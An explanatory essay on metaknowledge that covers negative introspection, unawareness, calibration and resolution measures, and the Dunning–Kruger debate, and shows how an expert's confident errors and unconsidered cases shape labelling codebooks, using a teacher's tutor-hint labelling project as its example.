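# Why people misjudge the limits of their own knowledge, and what this does to labelling work

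## What metaknowledge is and where labelling depends on it

Metaknowledge is a person's knowledge of what they know and what they do not know. In *Managing Overconfidence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992), Russo and Schoemaker distinguish it from primary knowledge, which is the facts, concepts and theories a person has accumulated. Knowing when to see a doctor is metaknowledge, and they think it matters more than how much medicine one knows. A person can have a lot of one kind of knowledge and little of the other. Someone who knows almost nothing about computers, and knows that, judges their own limits better than an engineer who takes every guess for a fact. Psychologists still use the word in this sense. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (2024), Han and Dunning use it to cover both how much a person knows and where that knowledge ends.

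Labelling work depends heavily on metaknowledge. In labelling, people sort pieces of data into categories so that researchers can count them or developers can train and test AI systems on them. Specialists in the subject often write the sorting rules, and a specialist's mistaken beliefs and oversights can affect the rules and, through them, thousands of labels.

### Knowing that one does not know

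Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, has a principle that amounts to perfect metaknowledge about one's own ignorance. Write $Kp$ for "the person knows that p". The principle of negative introspection is then

$$\neg Kp \rightarrow K\neg Kp$$

or in words: whoever does not know p knows that they do not know it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has an example in which the principle holds. Zoe cannot see her yard and hears no barking, so she cannot tell whether a dog is there. In the standard model, a person knows p when p is true in every situation that their information leaves open. Zoe's information leaves open one situation with a dog and one without. In both, she does not know that there is a dog, so by this definition she knows that she does not know it. Computer scientists and game theorists often build the principle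 into their models of ideal reasoners, but actual people break it in two ways.

Confident error is a wrong answer that the person giving it is sure of. Schwarz's textbook *Logic 2* uses such an error as a counterexample to the principle that people who don't know something always know that they don't. Misleading evidence convinces someone that p is false when p is true. She doesn't know that p is false, because nobody can know a falsehood, but she thinks she does, so she doesn't know that she lacks this knowledge. Stalnaker, in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, observes that she could not come to know that she lacks it without holding inconsistent beliefs.

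The conflict extends beyond one example, because negative introspection rules out confident error for anyone with consistent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Voorbraak (1993). Suppose someone believes that they know p, but p is false, so they do not know it. By negative introspection, they know that they do not know p. People believe what they know, so they also believe that they do not know p, which contradicts their belief that they do. Negative introspection therefore doesn't fit real people, since nobody is immune to feeling sure of something false.

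The other failure is the unconsidered case, a possibility that never came to the person's mind. Economists who study it call it unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. *Unawareness of Theorems* illustrates it with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson, who want to find out whether an intruder entered a stable. Watson cannot tell because it has not occurred to him that the dog did not bark, so he does not infer that there was no intruder. Zoe knows which question about a dog she cannot answer, whereas Watson has not thought of the question. More generally, *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) distinguishes a person who is uncertain of an event, and can conceive of it, from one who is unaware of it and does not have it in mind at all.

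Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, argued that uncertainty alone is for this reason a poor model of ignorance. Dekel and colleagues (1998) proved that the standard model cannot represent unawareness, and Schipper reproduces their proof. It starts from two assumptions that seem right. If a person is unaware of some event E, she is also unaware of her own unawareness of E. And if she is unaware of something, she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. Together these imply that a person who is unaware of E does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But nobody can know that they are unaware of E in particular, since they would have to be thinking of E to know it. So "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every possible state of the world, and in the standard model people know whatever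 is true in every state. She therefore both knows it and does not know it, and the model can avoid this contradiction only if nobody is ever unaware of anything. Later models avoid the problem by giving each person a smaller space of possibilities, containing only what that person has thought of.

The difference matters in practice because the remedies differ. Smithson (2019), in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, calls it probably the most important distinction among unknown unknowns. A person can root out a false conviction alone, by checking it against several sources, demanding stricter proof or trying to explain it to someone else. These methods require a belief to check, so for gaps in awareness Smithson recommends the company of people who know different things. He points out that only someone else can say what we are currently unaware of. In one of Schipper's examples, two people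 can each see what the other is missing but not what they are missing themselves. The owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit and knows that the buyer has never thought of it, while the buyer is aware of a possible innovation and knows that it has never occurred to the owner.

Unlike a mistake or an oversight, tacit knowledge is something a person uses correctly but cannot fully put into words. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, call this Polanyi's paradox, meaning that people often cannot accurately describe the rules they use to solve a problem. Tacit knowledge is closest to the "unknown knowns" in a well-known two-by-two table of knowns and unknowns, which Smithson traces to the philosopher Ann Kerwin. The match is loose because people can be aware of their tacit knowledge. A teacher may have accurate metaknowledge, in that she knows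 she can tell a good essay from a bad one, and still be unable to write down how she does it.

### How labelling works

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) define annotation as adding something to raw data so that people can use it for a further purpose. Labelling is the form people most often picture. Each piece of data is an item, the category it receives is its label, and the person or model that assigns the label is an annotator. Annotators may be specialists, trained assistants, paid online workers or AI systems. They follow a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for assigning labels.

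Suppose a teacher wants to find out whether students learn more from online tutors who give hints. She has 20,000 chat messages that tutors sent to students, and she wants each one labelled "hint" or "not a hint". Her codebook is one sentence long: *a message is a hint if it helps the student towards the answer without stating the answer*. Two assistants will apply it, as will a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. The labels will let her compare tutors and let a developer train a program to spot hints in new chats.

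Her metaknowledge first matters when she writes the rule, because she has to judge whether it captures what she does when she recognises a hint. Perhaps she counts "You're close" as a hint when the student has just switched methods, and as encouragement otherwise, without having noticed that she does so. The rule then leaves out this tacit knowledge. Or she may be sure that a question is never a hint, and add this to the codebook. Because of that one error, "What happens if you divide both sides by 4?" gets the wrong label every time.

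She also has to foresee ambiguous cases, the items whose label the codebook does not settle. For example, a tutor might solve a different problem of the same type from start to finish, or send a link to a video that contains the answer in its last minute. It is unclear whether either message helps the student towards the answer without stating it. If she never thinks of such messages, she will feel no doubt, and the one-sentence rule will look complete.

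Individual labels also depend on metaknowledge. Suppose the teacher labels a few hundred messages herself, as a standard for checking the others. She will get some wrong. If she hesitates over those, she can abstain by leaving them unlabelled or passing them to a colleague. If she is as sure of her wrong labels as of her right ones, the mistakes go into the standard. Researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that one choice they had to make was whether to ask annotators how certain they are.

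Annotation teams mostly judge quality by agreement, the extent to which different annotators give the same item the same label. Agreement is easy to calculate and catches many mistakes, but it can't catch a mistake that everyone makes. If both assistants and the LLM follow the teacher's rule about questions, they will all give the same wrong label.

### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and grouped annotation problems under five sources. Their definitions and remedies appear below, with examples from the teacher's invented project.

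| Source | What goes wrong | Remedies | In the teacher's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator does not follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give them feedback, or filter them out | A tired assistant goes by keywords and marks every message containing "try" as a hint |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information to fix the label | Improve the instructions or refine the categories | The rule does not cover a worked solution to a similar problem |
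| Impossibility | The data contain too little information to fix the label | Process the data again, or filter out the item | "Yes, that one" appears without the student's message before it |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions or refine the categories | The assistants differ over how much help a student ought to get |
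| Annotator identity | The annotator is not the kind of person whose judgement the project needs | Filter out annotators | The LLM rates which hints students like, a question for students |

Metaknowledge bears most directly on ambiguity, since a codebook has gaps where its author did not foresee a case or could not put her own practice into words. It matters less for error, because an annotator who notices a slip can correct it but is still subject to the fatigue that caused it. With impossible items, the annotator needs to recognise that nobody could decide from what is on the screen, and to abstain instead of guessing. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving annotators an explicit option for this. Subjectivity depends partly on metaknowledge. An assistant may fail to recognise that a personal view about good teaching is not a plain fact about the message, but even when both assistants see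 that they are applying different values, they can still disagree. Annotator identity has nothing to do with metaknowledge, since the LLM would still not be a student even if it assessed its own abilities flawlessly.

One kind of bad label doesn't fit these headings. An assistant who applies the teacher's mistaken rule about questions is following clear instructions. Harvey and colleagues would catch the problem at another stage, when they ask whether the labels capture the concept they are supposed to measure. This check matters more for an expert's confident errors, because retraining the assistants or clarifying the wording would not expose them.

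When managers mistake one source of disagreement for another, annotators often bear the consequences. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that managers tend to treat all labels with low agreement as annotator error, rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators and withholding their pay. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from ambiguous instructions or impossible items. Where the instructions were ambiguous, the person who wrote the codebook mistook a gap in it for carelessness by the annotators.

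### Where the claim about missed cases comes from

*Co-DETECT* (2025) attributes gaps in codebooks to a lack of metaknowledge, but neither of the two works it cites supports so strong a claim. The paper introduces a tool in which an LLM labels an expert's data and flags items that the codebook leaves open. According to its introduction, "humans struggle to identify edge cases due to a lack of metaknowledge", where "edge cases" means ambiguous cases. It cites Fügener and colleagues (2022) and Evans and Foster (2011) as having shown this.

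Evans and Foster (2011), in *Metaknowledge*, use the word differently, to mean knowledge about scientific knowledge. Researchers harvest it in bulk from electronic publications, and it covers regularities in what scientists claim and the beliefs, preferences and strategies behind those claims. Evans and Foster hope it will help science find areas that need re-examination. This loosely resembles a person finding their own blind spots, but the work concerns the scientific literature, not people's ability to assess themselves.

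Fügener and colleagues define metaknowledge as the ability to assess one's own capabilities. For this definition they cite Evans and Foster, a reference they probably took from another paper, and a 1998 chapter by Lories, Dardenne and Yzerbyt from a book on metacognition, the psychologists' term for thinking about one's own thinking. The published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, also lists Russo and Schoemaker's article, which would have been a sounder source for the definition.

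The experiments by Fügener and colleagues do concern self-assessment. They asked paid online workers to classify photographs of animals and everyday objects, and found them poor at judging which pictures to hand over to an AI system. This is evidence about how well people know when to doubt a single label. The workers wrote no rules and were not chosen for expertise. The experiments were also designed to exclude cases the workers had not thought of. Because people might not know that a particular category existed, the researchers showed ten possible categories beside every picture, one of them correct. A teacher drafting a codebook has no such list of the messages it will have to cover.

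So the claim in *Co-DETECT* may well be true, but those two citations don't test it. There are also other possible explanations, including two that the paper itself mentions, which are that experts struggle to articulate what they know and that a user may have little insight into the data at the start. The second is a lack of primary knowledge, not metaknowledge. A teacher who has read 50 of her 20,000 messages, and knows it, will miss cases even though she judges the limits of her knowledge correctly.

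The paper's small survey also suggests this. Of ten users, five of them co-authors, seven said before trying the tool that they already knew of some ambiguous cases in their data, and eight said that they usually read through samples by hand to look for them. People who look for gaps evidently suspect that there are some. Schipper allows that a person can know there may be things they have never thought of, without being able to name any.

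## How metaknowledge is measured

Researchers usually measure metaknowledge by asking people how sure they are. A person labels items or answers questions, and after each one says how likely the answer is to be right. The researcher compares these confidence ratings with the results. Some studies ask only for one overall estimate at the end, such as how many answers were right or how many other people the person outscored. The long dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect, the best-known finding about how people misjudge their own abilities, is largely about how much researchers can learn from an overall estimate.

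### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If an annotator is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the labels she gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, so a negative value means underconfidence. An annotator who is 90% sure on average and gets 75% right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

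An annotator can be badly calibrated even if she is not overconfident on average. Suppose she reports 100% confidence in half her labels and 60% in the other half, and gets 80% right in each half. Her average confidence matches her accuracy of 80%, but she is wrong about one in five of the labels she is certain of. In a spelling experiment by Adams and Adams (1960), people who claimed to be certain were also right about 80% of the time.

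Psychologists also call people overconfident when they rank themselves too high relative to others. This is a separate mistake, because someone can know their own score exactly and still get their rank wrong by misjudging other people's scores.

### Resolution and separation

Good calibration does not by itself help anyone find mistakes. For example, two annotators might each label 100 messages from tutors as "hint" or "not a hint" and get 80 right. Annotator A says she is 80% sure of every label. Annotator B says he is 95% sure of 60 labels, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% sure of the other 40, of which 23 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each stated confidence equals the percentage of those labels that are right.

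Now suppose the teacher who runs the project has time to recheck 40 labels from each. B's 40 doubtful labels contain 17 of his 20 errors. A's ratings don't help the teacher find errors, so she has to pick 40 labels at random and finds 8 errors on average. If she corrects every error she finds, B's labels end up 97% right and A's about 88%.

B has better resolution, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy measured it by grouping forecasts by stated confidence and checking how far the share of right answers in each group lies from the overall share. B's groups lie at 0.95 and 0.575, and his overall share is 0.80, so his resolution is

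$$0.6\,(0.95-0.80)^2 + 0.4\,(0.575-0.80)^2 = 0.034$$

A has only one group, and its share of right answers is the overall share, so her resolution is 0.

The psychologist Frank Yates used a simpler measure, separation, which is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. B's confidence averages 84.2% when he is right and 63.1% when he is wrong, so his separation is 21 points, while A's is 0.

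Separation can change while overconfidence hardly does. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 trainee doctors diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence. Their average rating was 6.20 on correct diagnoses and 5.20 on incorrect ones, and more of their diagnoses were incorrect than correct. Half of the trainees had received feedback on their performance, which made them less confident when they were right but had no detectable effect on their confidence when they were wrong. The separation between the two averages was 1.2 points without feedback and 0.8 with it.

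### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines calibration and resolution in one number. Write $f_i$ for the stated probability that label $i$ is right, and let $o_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared difference:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. An annotator who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever her accuracy. A scores 0.160 and B scores 0.126.

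Murphy split the score into three parts. Suppose an annotator gives $n_k$ labels with confidence $f_k$, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them are right, while $\bar{o}$ is the share right among all $N$ labels. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

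The formula follows from grouping labels by confidence. Within each group, the average squared difference is $(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2$ plus $\bar{o}_k(1-\bar{o}_k)$. The second term remains even when the confidence equals the group's accuracy, because each label is either right or wrong. Averaged over all the groups, this term equals the overall $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus the resolution.

Despite its name, "reliability" measures calibration error, so a high value is bad. Both annotators have a reliability of 0. Their uncertainty is also the same, at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, because they are equally accurate. Their scores differ only by B's resolution of 0.034.

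A third annotator, C, shows why it helps to look at the parts. He gives the same labels as B and doubts the same 40, but he is far too confident. He says 99% where B says 95%, and 90% where B says 57.5%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% | 95.4% |
| Reliability (calibration error) | 0 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
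| Separation, in points | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.169 |
| Errors among the 40 labels to recheck | 8 on average | 17 | 17 |

C has the worst Brier score of the three, but his ratings are as good as B's and much better than A's for deciding what to recheck. Resolution does not change when someone relabels the confidence levels, whereas separation shrinks when someone keeps all their ratings within a narrow range. A project needs calibration to report how likely its labels are to be right, and resolution to find the wrong ones. C's overconfidence does little harm to finding wrong labels as long as someone looks at his lowest ratings rather than his average.

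### Meta-d'

Resolution can never exceed the uncertainty term, which is 0.16 for someone who gets 80% right but only 0.0475 for someone who gets 95% right. The more accurate annotator will usually have lower resolution because she makes fewer errors to pick out. Psychologists who compare people of different ability therefore often use meta-d' (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), which *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) explains as follows. Meta-d' is based on d', a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. Each item gives the person some inner evidence, the evidence from each kind of item forms a bell curve, and d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. An annotator who favours neither label and gets 80% right has a d' of about 1.7. If her confidence drew on all the evidence behind her labels, d' would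 determine how well it separated her right answers from her wrong ones. Meta-d' is the d' that an annotator whose confidence did use all the evidence would need to produce her actual ratings. It is usually lower than d', since confidence may draw on only part of the evidence or on a faded memory of it. The ratio of meta-d' to d', called metacognitive efficiency, estimates how much of the available information reaches a person's confidence. Annotator A's ratio is 0, because her ratings never vary.

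### The hard-easy effect

In many experiments, people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it can make groups look different when their metaknowledge is the same. Suppose a specialist and a newcomer label the same messages, both report 80% confidence in every label, and neither can tell which of their own labels are wrong. If the specialist gets 95% right and the newcomer 65%, the usual measure rates the specialist as 15 points underconfident and the newcomer as 15 points overconfident. This gap comes entirely from their difference in accuracy, though it could be mistaken for a difference in temperament or self-knowledge. If the specialist got only 65% right on harder messages and still reported 80% confidence, she would look as overconfident as the newcomer.

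Some of the tendency for people to look more overconfident on harder questions comes from the arithmetic. A person who gets everything right cannot be overconfident, and a person guessing between two labels cannot be underconfident, since it makes no sense to choose a label while thinking the other one more likely. Chance also contributes, because researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence and then compare the result with accuracy. An unlucky run of wrong answers therefore makes a question look harder and the people answering it look more overconfident. When Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) controlled for such problems, the effect almost disappeared. Juslin had argued earlier that people are well calibrated on questions drawn at random from a natural setting, and that experimenters may produce overconfidence by choosing misleading questions.

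Whatever its cause, the effect makes raw overconfidence a bad basis for comparing groups. Merkle (2009) concluded that nearly all judges show the effect in realistic situations, so finding it in one person reveals little about them. A fair comparison needs groups with similar accuracy, or a measure that adjusts for differences in accuracy, such as metacognitive efficiency. Any claim that experts know their limits better than other people needs such a comparison, and Han and Dunning examined that claim with measures of this kind. The need is even greater in studies that sort people by score and then compare how much each group overestimates itself.

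### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed that unskilled people have a dual burden. Such people make mistakes because they lack knowledge, and they would need that same knowledge to notice the mistakes. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and then see nothing wrong with the sentence.

They gave students at Cornell University four tests: one of humour, one of grammar and two of logical reasoning. In the humour test, students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings followed those of professional comedians. (Eight comedians replied, and the researchers dropped one whose taste did not match the others'.) The grammar test and the first logic test had 20 multiple-choice questions each. The second logic test had ten card problems, in which students had to say which of four cards they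 would turn over to check a rule. After each test, students estimated how they ranked among their peers, on a scale where the 50th percentile is average. In three of the tests they also estimated how many answers they had got right. Kruger and Dunning then divided the students into quarters by score. The bottom quarter did as follows:

| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual number right | Estimated number right |
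|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low. In logic, for example, they were at the 86th percentile but put themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning thought these students misjudged other people rather than themselves, and a follow-up to the grammar test supports this. Students from the top and bottom quarters came back some weeks later and graded five other students' papers. After seeing how the others did, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank. The bottom students graded less accurately and did not lower their estimates.

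Scientific American points out that percentiles make the misjudgement look larger than it is. On a logic test, the bottom quarter of scorers overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points but their score by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 percentage points, which is still a large error.

### How noise produces the same graph

An invented example gives nearly the same result without any dual burden. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, so everyone guesses their rank at random, and the average guess is the 65th percentile because people are generally optimistic. If a researcher divides them into quarters by score, the average guess in every quarter is 65. The bottom quarter are actually at about the 12th percentile, so they overestimate their rank by about 53 points. The top quarter are at about the 88th, so they underestimate theirs by about 23. A graph of these results seems to show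 that the unskilled are much worse at judging themselves, although everyone is equally bad at it.

Kruger and Dunning's logic data come close to the invented example. The bottom quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter at the 68th, and the correlations between students' scores and their various self-estimates were between 0.05 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from chance. The poker players in Park and Santos-Pinto's *Overconfidence in Tournaments* (2010) fit the example even better. Their forecasts of how they would rank in a tournament were random guesses with an optimistic slant. Chess players were also too optimistic, but their forecasts contained some information.

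Noise in the test adds to the problem because some people land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck. Their scores understate their ability, which makes their self-estimates look too high. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people with an extreme result on one measure tend to be less extreme on another. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that regression and general optimism together explain the Dunning–Kruger graph.

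Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times the top quarter's. But this reply fails if people are also optimistic, because optimism increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top, as in the invented example.

Their training experiment is better evidence. After the card problems, half the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve them, and then everyone marked which of their own answers were right. In the bottom quarter, trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. Trained students also lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Bad luck on the test can't explain that change, because the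 scores stayed the same. The change shows that learning the right method lets people see their old mistakes. But the card problems are an unusual test, on which students in the bottom quarter got almost nothing right. A student with one wrong idea about the rule could apply it to all ten problems and feel confident in every answer, much like a teacher who is sure that a question is never a hint. The experiment is good evidence about that kind of confident error, but weaker evidence about why people overestimate themselves on a varied exam.

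Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, tried to correct for noise in test scores. They asked 124 students to estimate their results in a course exam, then used a second exam five weeks later to measure how stable the students' performance was. Ranks on the two exams correlated at 0.52, so luck and other temporary influences mattered a good deal. The researchers divided the slope of the line relating estimates to scores by this correlation to calculate what the slope would be if the exam measured ability perfectly. The bottom quarter had overestimated their rank by 49 percentile points, and the correction reduced this by only about 5. It reduced their overestimate of their score from 8.4 to 7.2 points out of 40. In Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, the record of a talk and conversation, Dunning still responds to the objection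 about statistical noise by saying that critics overlook established corrections for it.

The correction accounts for noise in the exam but not in the guesses. In the invented example, the graph would look the same even if the test were flawless. Ehrlinger and colleagues therefore ruled out one explanation but not the related, more serious one.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) raised an objection by applying the hard-easy effect to people's estimates of their rank. When a task seemed easy, nearly everyone thought they had beaten most others, so the worst performers were the least accurate. When it seemed hard, nearly everyone ranked themselves low, and the worst performers were the most accurate. Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that the 1999 tests were not easy, and that poor performers also overestimate themselves on real exams and in debating tournaments. In one tournament, the bottom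 quarter of debaters thought they had won 59% of their matches but had won 22%. This shows that the pattern is common outside the laboratory, but not that poor performers have worse insight, because the findings of Burson and colleagues concern how hard a task feels, and a debater who misses the flaws in his own case may find debating easy.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, went further and called the whole effect an artefact. They asked 665 students in Moscow to predict their exam grades, with a bonus point for coming close. Grades run from 0 to 100, so a student who deserves 95 can guess at most 5 points too high but up to 95 too low, and the reverse is true of a student near 0. A model with only random error and these limits produced the familiar curve. But to follow the students' average predictions closely at both ends, the model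 needed random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, whereas the students' real errors had a standard deviation of 13. With errors of realistic size, it matched the weak students' predictions better than the strong students'. The limits of the scale clearly contribute to the effect, but these data don't show that they fully explain it.

### Two models of self-assessment

Averages for four groups can't show whether unskilled people have less insight. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, modelled both possibilities mathematically and collected enough data to compare the models.

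In their models, people estimate their ability as a statistician would. They begin with some belief about how good they are, and revise it according to how each question seemed to go. A person of ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

but people sometimes misjudge whether they have solved it. If they do so with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that they believe they got it right is

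$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

(The full version also allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.) When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, this comes to 0.5 for everybody, so people learn nothing about themselves from taking the test and their estimates don't change. Even when $\varepsilon$ is 0, the models predict that low scorers will overestimate themselves and high scorers will underestimate themselves, because the initial belief pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle. So the general shape of the Dunning–Kruger graph is what one would expect from reasonable people with limited evidence.

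The two models differ only in $\varepsilon$, which is the same for everyone in the first and falls as a person's score rises in the second. The second model expresses Kruger and Dunning's idea mathematically. The researchers repeated the grammar test with 3,515 people and the logic test with 3,543, all recruited on an online platform for paid tasks. The second model fitted better on both tests. In logic, its best estimate was that someone with no right answers misjudges 50% of their answers, which is no better than chance, and that someone with a perfect score misjudges 35%. The corresponding estimates for grammar were 45% and 35%.

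The samples are large enough to give strong statistical evidence of a difference, but the difference is small. Letting $\varepsilon$ vary reduced the model's total squared error by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quarter, as earlier researchers had done, the two models looked almost the same. The model with a fixed $\varepsilon$ therefore reproduces nearly all of the Dunning–Kruger curve without assuming that low scorers have any special lack of insight.

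McIntosh and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion by asking people how confident they were in individual answers. They showed 151 students and graduates patterns with one piece missing and asked them to choose which of two candidates completed each pattern. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. In another 90, people rated their confidence after each choice, and at the end they estimated how well they had done overall. Measuring skill on one set of puzzles and errors in self-estimates on another removes most of the regression to the mean that a noisy test produces.

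The less skilled people's confidence contained less information about which answers were right, but only in proportion to how little information they had for solving the puzzles. Their metacognitive efficiency was no lower than anyone else's. They were also less confident than the better performers, as they should have been. McIntosh and colleagues found that the overestimation in people's overall estimates came overwhelmingly from their low scores rather than from any feature of their confidence ratings.

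The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jansen and colleagues' $\varepsilon$ covers everything that stops someone from recognising a right answer, including lack of knowledge. In both studies, low performers were worse at recognising right answers. McIntosh and colleagues add that low performers make normal use of the little they know. But McIntosh and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle on 151 people with a university background, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect.

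### Chess players who know their ratings

A common explanation for poor self-assessment is that people seldom get clear feedback. Tournament chess players get a lot of it through their Elo rating, a public number that closely tracks their results, rising when they win and falling when they lose. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years.

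On average, players put their true ability 89 points above their rating. Under the usual Elo formula, a player who is $D$ points stronger than an opponent can expect a share of the points equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

which for 89 points is 0.625. The average player was in effect claiming to deserve five of every eight points against someone with an identical rating. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high. Players with low ratings overestimated themselves most, and those at the top were well calibrated.

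Some of these players may have been improving faster than their ratings showed. This was probably not the main reason for the overconfidence, since a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. The players also cannot have been confused about what "good at chess" means, as people might be about "a good sense of humour".

APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* presents the chess result as a clear illustration of Dunning's account, in which people who lack expertise can't tell that they lack it, but the result fits that account less well than it seems to. A weak player may be unable to see why her moves are bad, but she needs no chess skill to read her rating. She doesn't accept the rating, and motivation or wishful thinking could explain that just as well as a lack of insight could. The study is strong evidence that optimism about oneself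 survives good feedback, but only weak evidence about why that optimism is greatest among weak players.

### What survives of the effect

People who do badly on a test tend to overestimate how they did, and they would do so even if the test were free of noise. Vague guesses and a general tendency to optimism are enough to explain most of the overestimate. Low performers are probably also somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, since judging an answer draws on the same knowledge as producing it. But the evidence does not support the claim that made the Dunning–Kruger effect famous, that this lack of insight is the main reason the unskilled overrate themselves. There is even less support for the popular version, in which the least competent people are the most confident. In creativity, the effect itself is in doubt, as *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect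 in creativity* reports.

This is a reason for the teacher with the tutors' messages not to judge her assistants by asking them at the end how well they did. Their answers will mostly reflect how optimistic they are. She will learn more if they rate their confidence on each message and she checks those ratings against labels she trusts. She should look at resolution as well as the average.

### Cases that never receive a rating

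All these measures need an item and an answer, so they can be applied to the labels the teacher has given but not to the unconsidered case, a kind of message she has never thought of. She could be perfectly calibrated on 500 messages and still write a codebook with no rule for links to videos. If one of the 500 contains such a link, she has to decide how to label it, and the case is no longer unconsidered. She could instead state how sure she is that the codebook covers everything. With enough codebooks, a researcher could check whether people's estimates are calibrated, but an estimate of 90% would not tell the teacher what is missing.

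People can also give a high rating because they haven't considered a possibility. Suppose the teacher labels "Watch this, it might help" as a hint and is 99% sure, because it has not occurred to her that the video might state the answer. If it does, her results will contain one confident wrong label, which would look the same as an error caused by her firm belief in a false rule.

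## Why people fail to notice what they do not know

Many psychologists think people infer how sure they are of an answer from cues, such as how quickly it came to them, rather than reading their certainty directly from memory. A wrong answer can come just as quickly as a right one, and cues of this kind explain a good deal of confident error. People overlook cases they haven't considered for a simpler reason. A case that never comes to mind provides no cue, so it can't make anyone less sure.

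### How people infer what they know

Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still feel certain that they would recognise it. Joseph Hart (1965) found that such feelings were right more often than chance. He suggested that the mind has a monitor that detects whether a memory is stored, even when the person can't retrieve it.

Asher Koriat (1993) argued that people don't need a monitor to have a feeling of knowing. The feeling comes from whatever they retrieve when they search their memory, such as a first letter, a rhythm, or the title of a film the actor was in. To test this, he had people memorise short strings of letters, then write down as many of the letters as they could and rate how likely they were to recognise the whole string. The more letters they wrote down, the surer they felt, whether the letters were right or wrong. Their ratings still predicted recognition fairly well,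 but only because most of the letters they recalled were right. On this account, the feeling of knowing is usually reliable because what people recall is usually right, but it misleads them when they recall a lot that is wrong.

People can mistake familiarity with parts of a question for knowledge of its answer. Reder and Ritter (1992) showed people arithmetic problems and gave them less than a second to say whether they would retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. After people had seen a pair of numbers many times, they more often chose to retrieve the answer, even when the researchers had changed the operation and so made it a new problem.

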